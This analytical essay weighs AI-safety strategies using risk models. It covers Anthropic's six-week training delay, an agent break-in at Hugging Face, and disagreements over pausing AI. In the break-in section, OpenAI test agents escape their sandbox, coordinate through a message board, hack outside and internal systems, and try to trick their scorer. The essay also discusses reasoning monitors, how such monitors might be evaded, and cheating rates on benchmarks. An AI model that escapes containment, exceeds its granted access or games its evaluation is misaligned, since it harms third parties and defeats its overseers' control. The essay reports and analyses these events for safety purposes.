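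He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab, that labs in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought proposals for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. They can learn far more from current models. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

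The November essay also proposed a "speed limit" that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. But Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

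The best outside evidence for his first reason came from METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge how strong it is.

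### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the next day. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

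The delay shrinks because Anthropic has postponed one training run and not its research. Its staff can go on testing ideas with the models they have, and use what they learn in the January run. A simplified calculation, which is not the group's own model, shows the effect. Suppose researchers work at speed 1 with today's models and at speed *g* with the next one. If the next model arrives 42 days late, they spend 42 days at speed 1 instead of speed *g*. Once they have it, making up the lost work takes

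42 × (g − 1)/g days

If the next model makes AI research 5% faster, delaying it by six weeks sets research back two days. At 8%, the setback is about three days, and if the model doubled the speed of research, it would be 21 days. The setback therefore depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research. That speedup is also Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

Two other assumptions could change the result further. The delay would postpone dangerous abilities by the full six weeks if a model became dangerous mainly because of the pretraining run itself and research in the meantime did nothing to replace that run. If another company was going to reach those abilities first, the delay would not postpone them at all. Amodei acknowledges that continuing research will offset part of the delay, though by no means all of it. His claim can be true of Anthropic's next model even if the dangerous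 abilities that come later arrive almost as early as they would have without the delay.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it applies again to each new system. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in place throughout AI's takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers carry on during each wait with the last model they were free to use, which is only slightly worse. By this estimate, even the wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would gain about a third of the shorter period he hoped for in September.

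### What the delay is for

If the delay is meant to give everyone more time, a grader can multiply the months gained by the value of a month. The table uses the earlier values of 0.1 percentage points for the tractable-alignment grader and 0.5 for the hard-alignment grader.

| Time gained | Months | Value, tractable-alignment | Value, hard-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days (the training delay, as modelled) | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
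| 37 days (a 14-day wait throughout takeoff) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 42 days (the training delay, if it counted in full) | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 126 days (a 60-day wait throughout takeoff) | 4.1 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

Both graders approve of the delay, and both should find it very small. Shorter timelines would make it worth more. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance that disaster kills very large numbers of people in six months. This view is unusual even among people who fear catastrophe. If the hard-alignment grader's estimate of the time left fell from two years to six months, and the value of a month rose in proportion, the 2.5 days would be worth 0.16 points.

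Anthropic's own safety work gets the full six weeks. Some of that work, such as improving the alignment of the pretraining data, helps the next model only if it is done before the training run. Suppose the extra work would cut the risk by 0.1 points (an invented figure) if it was the right kind. The graders usually put the chance that it is the right kind at 0.7 and 0.05, so the work is worth 0.07 points to the tractable-alignment grader and 0.005 to the hard-alignment grader. The first grader then gives the safety work about eight times as much credit as the time gained, and for the second the ratio is reversed. Security work is an exception, because a grader who thinks alignment is hard also has reason to fear that thieves will steal a powerful model and add another competitor to the race. However, Anthropic could have moved many of the same staff to this work without delaying the run,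 and the delay deserves no credit for work that would have happened anyway.

The delay may matter most as an example. By the figures above, an industry-wide 60-day wait would gain about fifty times as much time as the training delay. If the announcement raises the chance of a rule requiring such a wait by more than two percentage points, its example is worth more than the delay itself. The two graders should agree about this even if they value a month differently, because both benefits are measured in time gained. With Lifland's estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months, the threshold is four points.

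There is some evidence that rivals respond. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September proposal, and that OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. But Anthropic was not the first to hold back a training run. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test its Astra model. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Amodei sees a tension in leading by example, because a company in front has more influence on others but also speeds up the field.

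### The charge that safety warnings are marketing

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, in an offering that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* calls the largest on record, at $81 billion. Critics have long suspected that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, traces the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Amodei led the research team that built it. The blogger argues that each of Anthropic's warnings this year has come shortly before or after a product launch or a step towards the share sale.

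The blogger's best point is that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Meanwhile, the company released its products for the season, including two models on 9 November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one pretraining run and needed its computers for the next stage of that model.

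Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. Another commenter expected an employee to expose the company if the delay was a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

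The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The post mentions four such events between the two essays: model releases on 22 September and 9 November, the filing on 26 October and the listing on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events, so Amodei would have invited the charge by publishing on almost any date that autumn.

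A grader's risk model also affects how convincing they find the charge that the motive was commercial. Someone who thinks the danger is real needs no further explanation for a warning about it, while someone who sees AI as a normal technology has more reason to look for another. The motive doesn't change how many days the delay gained, but it matters for future delays, because a company that slows down for publicity will probably stop when a rival takes its customers.

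### Protection from competition

Other critics focus on the law Amodei wants rather than the delay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A company with $81 billion in new money can bear government testing, resident evaluators and a waiting period more easily than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. The Tech Trenches post makes the same complaint and contrasts the essay with Anthropic's October draft bill.

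Amodei's proposal is less protective than that draft. It covers only labs at or near the frontier, leaves states free to go further in most areas, and keeps companies liable for harm their carelessness causes. A waiting period would also hurt the leading lab most, because it would have to go without the best model. President Trump found the whole idea implausible for another reason, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The normal-technology grader would share the worry about the cost of entry, but could welcome the 18,000 security repairs without accepting anything else in the essay.

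### A first step, or too little

The delay partly resembles the unilateral pause that Geoffrey Irving defends. Irving argues that one company can pause more easily than a whole industry because it can define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition as others join. His pause would stop much more research, however, and would end if nobody followed, whereas Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whatever its rivals do. Some lab employees already supported a joint slowdown. In July, 1,224 of them asked the US government to help develop the tools for one, in an appeal that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

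An obvious risk of the delay is that China would use the time to catch up. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In the model, a rise in the laggard's own fear of catastrophe ends that situation, but cutting its supply of chips does not. On this view, an American delay helps coordination only if it persuades Beijing that the danger is real. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the American lead, since holding back releases leaves Chinese labs with less to copy. This reasoning supports Anthropic's pause on general release more clearly than its training delay, which slows the company's own progress.

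Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The group expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small, and never explains how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and had to stop.

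Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI and 60% when a rival does, leaving the race is a bad bet. To extend the example, suppose that Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first and that a global pause would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95%. Staying in then gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Stopping gives 60% unless it leads to a pause, so stopping is better only if it has at least a 29% chance of producing one. For a more pessimistic grader, who would replace the 80% and 60% with 10% and 5%, a 3% chance is enough. Dearnaley and Lifland could therefore agree about how rivals and governments would react and still disagree about whether six weeks is a sensible compromise.

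### What 2027 could show

If Anthropic starts the run in January, that will reveal little, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both do so. Extending the delay would be more informative, especially if a rival had just released a better model. It would also be more informative if the METR staff working inside the company confirmed when the run was due to start, when it started and what standard it had to meet. Anthropic decides how much access they get, and Mowshowitz reports that they have had less than employees do.

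An auditor could also check the 14-day wait. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each model with an auditor and use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. If Anthropic adopted a check like this before any law required it, the marketing explanation would be much weaker.

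Anthropic's lobbying once a bill has a text will test the protection charge. The charge would be weaker if Anthropic supported a federal minimum that states can exceed, with waiting periods that bind Anthropic itself, and stronger if it returned to the terms of the October draft. The coordination reading depends on other labs adopting delays or waiting periods of their own. If none do and Anthropic drops its experiment, that won't prove the experiment was a sham, because Irving's version of a pause also ends when nobody follows.

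Better measurements of how much each new model speeds up research would be the most useful evidence for those who call the delay too little. If the gain is far above 5 to 8%, a six-week delay sets research back by more than two or three days, but the time left for alignment is also running out faster.

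## The Hugging Face break-in: an event that changed both risk estimates and verdicts

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, one of which was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody chose the break-in, so graders can't call it a success or a mistake, as they can with a grant or a law. But it changed many people's estimates of the risk, and some of them used it to regrade decisions made years earlier.

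### What the agents did and why

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from most other agents. But the agents exchanged messages through an internal server, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. Some also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began.

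OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on the company's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task in the test. But after reading a published description of the test, they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

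Investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Platformer explains that people had previously believed the agents wanted the answer key, which the agents no longer needed. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

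This conclusion about motive has some weaknesses. The investigators had too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself responsible for about 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

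### Competing readings

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the break-in as proof that alignment is failing. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he wrote that it matched earlier predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. He thinks an AI fails the test when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that this incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with those of six months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, was most worried by how well the agents cooperated. Some persuaded others to end their own runs, and so risk failing their tasks, to find out how the scorer would react.

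OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its models were misaligned, but much of its explanation concerns monitoring. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later trials, adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made attacks on computer infrastructure over 100 times rarer. Eric Brandwine of Amazon took a similar view, saying the incident was less about models going rogue than about the infrastructure and controls around them (SC Media, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*).

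OpenAI's estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, because the company improved their ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the break-in. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant.

A third reading is that the agents simply pursued an assigned task too hard. In July OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. One reader of the *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong blamed the test, because roughly 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The reader wanted developers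 to stop using it.

Impossible tasks help explain how the attack began, but they don't explain everything that followed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started gaining access and collecting credentials that might help the group. It also found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Other agents in the same situation refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

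Each of these readings can fit more than one risk model. A hard-alignment grader can accept that the agents were chasing a test score, because this grader fears relentless pursuit of the wrong goal. A tractable-alignment grader sees the hundredfold improvement as evidence of a working safeguard, but *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that layers of safeguards make public models look aligned when they are only under control. A normal-technology grader cares mainly about control and would welcome OpenAI's finding about monitoring. But the break-in weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control isn't particularly hard, because a leading company failed at it.

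Other tests provide some evidence about whether such behaviour gets worse as AI improves. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and they cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute found no clear link between ability and cheating, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, had a substantial effect. Cheating rates differed more between models on a newer benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok.

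Differences this large suggest that developers can reduce cheating, which favours the grader who assumes alignment is tractable. But five models are too few to rule out a trend, and a model that was good at hiding its cheating would score well on both tests. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the newer benchmark, warns that training may accidentally teach models to evade monitors.

### How people used it to grade earlier strategy

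Critics of lab engagement could point out that safety researchers had worked at OpenAI since its early days and the break-in still happened. Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had repeated warnings of such incidents and still left the model unsupervised. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had hacked real companies because a misunderstanding had given them open internet access. In one case the model identified the target as real and stopped. Mowshowitz counts both companies among the most responsible frontier labs.

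A defender of lab engagement could answer that OpenAI only had a monitoring system to switch on because people there had worked on safety. To choose between these verdicts, a grader has to know what OpenAI would have been like without those people. It might have tested the same model with no monitors, or it might not have had such a capable model by July 2026.

The break-in also embarrassed people who had relied on voluntary testing, because it happened during a test meant to make AI safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, complained that there was "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, believed the incident was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Some readers on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the terms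 of the investigation and could refuse access next time, and one wanted a law requiring companies to cooperate.

Greenblatt was more positive about the arrangement. He called OpenAI's decision to give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning an excellent precedent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to build on voluntary cooperation. Companies would record all such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst.

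People who had spent years warning the public could claim that events had proved them right. Mowshowitz credits the break-in and Coxon's resignation with waking up the public and Washington. But if one incident persuaded people whom years of argument had not, a grader might conclude that the arguments had achieved little. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay, for example, the writer says AI risk felt real for the first time after the break-in. Mowshowitz complains that many people still think the affair was a marketing stunt. The companies' earlier warnings about their own products may have made a real incident harder to believe.

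### How one event can change a verdict

Suppose two graders judge a past decision to support safety work at a frontier lab. Both think the work cut the risk by one percentage point if alignment is tractable and did nothing if it is hard. In the formula V = a·s − d·m, *s* is therefore 1, and *a* is the probability that alignment is tractable. They also agree that the decision raised the risk by 0.15 points by shortening the time to prepare. Before July, one grader gave a 30% probability that alignment is hard, and the other gave 80%.

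Now suppose both think that an event like the break-in was twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is tractable. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should double their odds that alignment is hard. Odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7, or 46%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, or 89%. All these numbers are invented.

| Probability that alignment is hard | *a* | V |
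|---|---|---|
| 30% before the break-in | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| 46% after it | 0.54 | +0.39 |
| 80% before the break-in | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 89% after it | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The more optimistic grader still calls the decision a success, while the more pessimistic one now calls it a mistake. Only the estimate of how hard alignment is has changed. The work and the time lost are the same, and neither grader has learned anything about what the decision caused.

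The optimist's estimate moved by 16 percentage points and the pessimist's by 9, but only the pessimist, who was already close to the flip point, changed verdict. V is zero when *a* is 0.15, so the flip point is an 85% probability that alignment is hard. If the odds double, only graders who start between about 74% and 85% cross it. Some graders outside that range change their risk estimates more than those who switch, but keep the same verdict.

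The factor of two depends on how a grader interprets the break-in. A grader who mainly blames the monitoring might think the break-in only 1.2 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. The pessimist would then move from 80% to 83% and still narrowly approve of the decision. A grader who sees a failure of alignment might choose a factor of five, which would move the optimist from 30% to 68%, but the optimist would still approve. The optimist's verdict would change only if the factor were above 13, while a factor of about 1.4 would change the pessimist's.

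If a grader judges decisions by what people could have known at the time, the new verdict applies only to supporting the same work today, because the original decision came before the July 2026 evidence.

### Counting the same event twice

A grader who has revised *a* has already counted the break-in as evidence that alignment is hard. Concluding that the safety work achieved nothing, because the break-in happened in spite of it, would count the same event twice. If the optimist set *s* to zero for this reason, V would fall from +0.39 to −0.15.

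One event can properly affect both estimates, but the second change needs its own justification. Suppose a break-in had an 80% chance of happening if alignment is hard and 40% if it is tractable, which gives the same factor of two. Suppose also that, in the tractable case, the optimist had thought it equally likely that the safety work would cut the risk by two points or by nothing, so that *s* averaged 1. If the work was effective, the chance of a break-in was 30%, and if it was useless, 50%. After the break-in, the probability that the work was effective falls from one half to three-eighths, because 30/(30 + 50) = 0.375. *s* then falls to 0.75, and V is

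0.54 × 0.75 − 0.15 = +0.25

This is lower than +0.39 but still a success. The extra reduction comes entirely from the gap between 30% and 50%, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. That gap might be large for a team responsible for OpenAI's monitoring, but it is probably close to zero for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, because hardly anyone would expect a board seat that Karnofsky left in 2021 to determine whether monitors were running in 2026.

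Supporters of lab engagement can make the same mistake in reverse. They might cite OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught the agents, first as evidence that alignment is tractable and then as proof that safety staff made the company safer. To support the second claim, they would need to show that the monitors would not have existed without those staff.

A related error is to treat similar incidents as independent evidence. If the break-in doubles the odds and an unrelated incident doubles them again, the optimist should move from 30% to 63%. But METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, and many may have the same cause, such as training that rewards cheating. Once a grader knows about that cause, another incident of the same kind adds little evidence.

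### Events that changed verdicts in other ways

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also changed people's minds, though more about politics than about alignment. Many people who had thought a global pause was hopeless reconsidered once the public and governments began to pay attention to AI. In the earlier calculation about safety jobs, such a change could lead someone to campaign instead of taking the job, even if they were no more pessimistic about alignment than before.

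Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, complains that some people changed their minds about a pause without publicly acknowledging their earlier mistake, and thinks this makes others more likely to repeat it. Whether their earlier position was a mistake depends on what they could have foreseen. Someone who correctly judged in 2021 that few politicians would listen had less to retract than someone who never asked what might make politicians listen.

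Reassuring evidence should change verdicts too. Language models have been easier to make friendly than early writing about AI risk suggested. Suppose this good behaviour was half as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. A grader who started with a 30% probability that alignment is hard should then fall to 18%, and one who started at 80% should fall to 67%, which raises the pessimist's V from +0.05 to +0.18. If the break-in then doubles the odds, both graders return to where they started. A grader who counts the break-in but ignores years of mostly good behaviour needs to explain why that behaviour was just as likely if alignment is hard.

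### Whether some risk models count everything as support

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that some pessimists have no such explanation. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI built with anything like current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory can't be tested in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining each new observation after the fact.

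Yudkowsky and Soares listed models blackmailing people, flattering users and cheating as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all rare and recognisably human vices. They compare the suspicion that friendly models are hiding bad motives to the fear that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence. They also doubt that humanity will get only one chance to align a dangerous AI. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not others, giving developers time to find and fix problems as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

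A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum page replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical and concern behaviour that may appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too, even if current models can't. S.K. adds in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so none would have a reason to try. On this view, current models' good behaviour is weak evidence of how later systems will behave.

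These replies explain why a pessimist can keep the theory even though today's models are friendly. If a theory predicts that weak models will behave well whether or not alignment is hard, their good behaviour can't count against it. But the pessimist then can't say that the theory predicted their bad behaviour, unless another part of it did. S.K. points to such a part, the claim that training gives AI systems goals that only resemble what their developers wanted. The break-in supports that claim, but it is much weaker evidence about the separate claim that capable AI will hide its goals until it can seize power, since Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

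Pessimists were also not the only people to make the prediction that came true. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that researchers knew about reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in an unintended way, before Yudkowsky wrote about AI safety. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist gained points for riding towards a target and lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. Pueyo argues in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that the pessimists' other predictions are now more likely to be right because they predicted an AI's escape from a closed test. That follows only to the extent that their rivals thought such an escape less likely. A LessWrong moderator who praised the METR report said they had expected broadly this kind of behaviour, but not the recruitment or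 the sacrifices.

If the break-in raises a probability, a year without one would have had to lower it. With the earlier chances of 80% and 40%, a year without any break-in would have been three times as likely if alignment is tractable as if it is not. The grader at 80% should then have fallen to 57%, and the one at 30% to about 13%. A pessimist who would have stayed at 80% after a quiet year, on the grounds that weak models have no reason to attack anyone, cannot justify rising to 89% after the break-in.

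The same check applies to optimists. If their belief that developers can fix problems as they arise survives both good behaviour and a break-in, it is no easier to test than the belief it opposes. Until AI is powerful enough to take over, both theories allow for models that are mostly helpful and sometimes cheat. They differ more over what happens after developers fix a problem. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that such training should also work on more capable models and in situations it didn't cover. A pessimist may expect the same behaviour to return in forms that monitors miss. If so, the next few generations of models could provide evidence against one of the two theories, provided both sides state in advance how much cheating they expect.

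## What the cases share, and disagreements that risk models do not explain

Six of the seven cases were decisions, and the seventh, the Hugging Face break-in, led people to reassess earlier decisions. The table gives the assumption that each verdict depended on in the worked examples. Those examples used mostly invented inputs, so the thresholds are useful mainly for comparing cases.

| Decision | Graded against | Assumption that turns the verdict | How far it must move |
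|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Keeping the money | How much the grant sped up AI | Past 1.5 days for the hard-alignment grader, past 3.5 months for the tractable-alignment grader |
| Research on human feedback (RLHF) | Not doing the research | The chance that the approach leads to alignment | If it sped up AI by four weeks: from 5% up to 46% for the hard-alignment grader, from 70% down to 9% for the tractable-alignment grader |
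| Taking a safety job at a frontier lab | Refusing it and campaigning for a pause | The chance that things go well without a pause | Below about 41%, though this threshold ranges from 10% to 81% depending on what a campaign achieves |
| Accepting voluntary safety policies | Having no such policies | How far they lower the chance of an effective law | From 30% to below 14% |
| Backing a weak AI bill | Holding out for a strong one | The chance that a strong law follows the weak one | Above about 5% for the hard-alignment grader; the tractable-alignment grader backs the weak bill anyway |
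| Anthropic's training delay | Starting the run in November | Whether other labs follow | Both graders approve regardless; a two-point rise in the chance of an industry-wide wait would double the delay's value |
| Safety work at a lab, regraded after the break-in | The same lab without that work | The probability that alignment is hard | Above 85% |

Only the rows on human feedback and the break-in depend directly on how difficult alignment is, and the row on safety jobs does so in part. The others depend on history, politics or what rivals will do. The risk model still matters in most of those rows, because it determines how much the other assumption would have to change to alter the verdict.

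### Where a risk model enters

Anyone judging a safety strategy has to choose a baseline to compare it with. In his case for joining Anthropic, Carlsmith switched his baseline from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which others carry on developing it. The choice between these baselines depends partly on a forecast of what rivals would do and partly on a moral judgment about whether other people's wrongdoing can excuse one's own.

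The value of extra time depends on more than how much time is left. In a public dispute with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Scott Alexander argued that if safety-minded people had stayed out of the labs, the world would have gained a couple of years that were worth very little. He thinks what matters is the time between people recognizing the danger and its arrival, and that slower AI would have postponed both equally. If he is right, *m*, the value of a month, was close to zero in the early years whatever p(doom) was. A grader who thinks theorists were using those years well would disagree.

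The same person can give different values to *a*, the chance that safety work addresses the real problem, for different generations of AI. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that better scoring of AI systems' work in training will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. A verdict on research into cheating by AI agents therefore depends on whether the grader has the next few generations or superintelligence in mind.

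Graders also need a standard for how much risk reduction is enough. Under the formula V = a·s − d·m, any net reduction is a success. Bensinger prefers the engineering standard, where the builder has to show that a design is safe. A measure that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% scores very well under the formula, but the remaining risk is still 500 times a limit of one in 10,000.

Bensinger also accused Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of applying the burden of proof unevenly. He said that, until somebody proves otherwise, they assume alignment is under control but governments cannot coordinate. Someone replied that the charge was somewhat reasonable against Anthropic but false about Open Philanthropy's staff.

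### Similar risk, opposite choices

If a risk model includes assumptions about treaties and company conduct, the claim that it determines a person's verdict on strategy is nearly true by definition. A narrower test considers only p(doom), timelines and alignment difficulty, and many people reach verdicts that their views on these three would not predict.

Alexander and the alignment researcher Alex Turner both put p(doom) at 25%, but Alexander opposes telling worried employees to quit, while Turner quit Google DeepMind. Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, explains that Turner objected to a Pentagon contract without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner thought the contract broke a promise Google had made when it bought DeepMind. He left even though he thinks technical alignment research is going better than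 expected.

Alexander quotes Amodei as also giving a 25% chance that things go really badly. But another participant in the dispute with Bensinger believes Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%. If so, most of his 25% concerns other dangers, and his number is closer to Turner's and Alexander's than his risk model is.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. In the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that Amodei also mostly agreed with Coxon and concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That conclusion goes too far, because whether rival developers would hold back is a factual question. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI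 and China, and that this fear could serve to justify pushing ahead.

The two men also differ less than their choices suggest. In the posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, Coxon asked lab researchers to call for different conditions, but he did not tell them all to resign. Hubinger's public warning, made while he kept his job, came close to what Coxon had asked for.

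Christiano thinks the risk is very high, and he engages with the labs. He told Patel that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if the labs go as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms, and he has recently joined OpenAI's board.

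### Different risk, the same verdict

Stephen Casper is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue AI but supports a pause. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he told Shapira that he would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He fears that a few companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker, and better alignment could make that outcome easier to reach. Shapira, who is far more worried about rogue AI, agrees about slowing down but was dismayed by his view of alignment research.

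Someone who expects alignment to succeed may still favor a pause. Dai thinks that AI welfare, concentrated power and AI-driven manipulation may all need a pause of several decades, because some of them depend on unsolved philosophical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI #197* that nobody has a good plan for superintelligence even if it is aligned. A grader who accepts either argument can set *a* at 1 for alignment research and still oppose building the system.

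Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about timelines but share several conclusions. Erdil, a founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself through software alone within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they agreed that the world needs a workable plan and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Their disagreement about timelines therefore affected when they would act more than what they would prepare for.

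### What else divides graders

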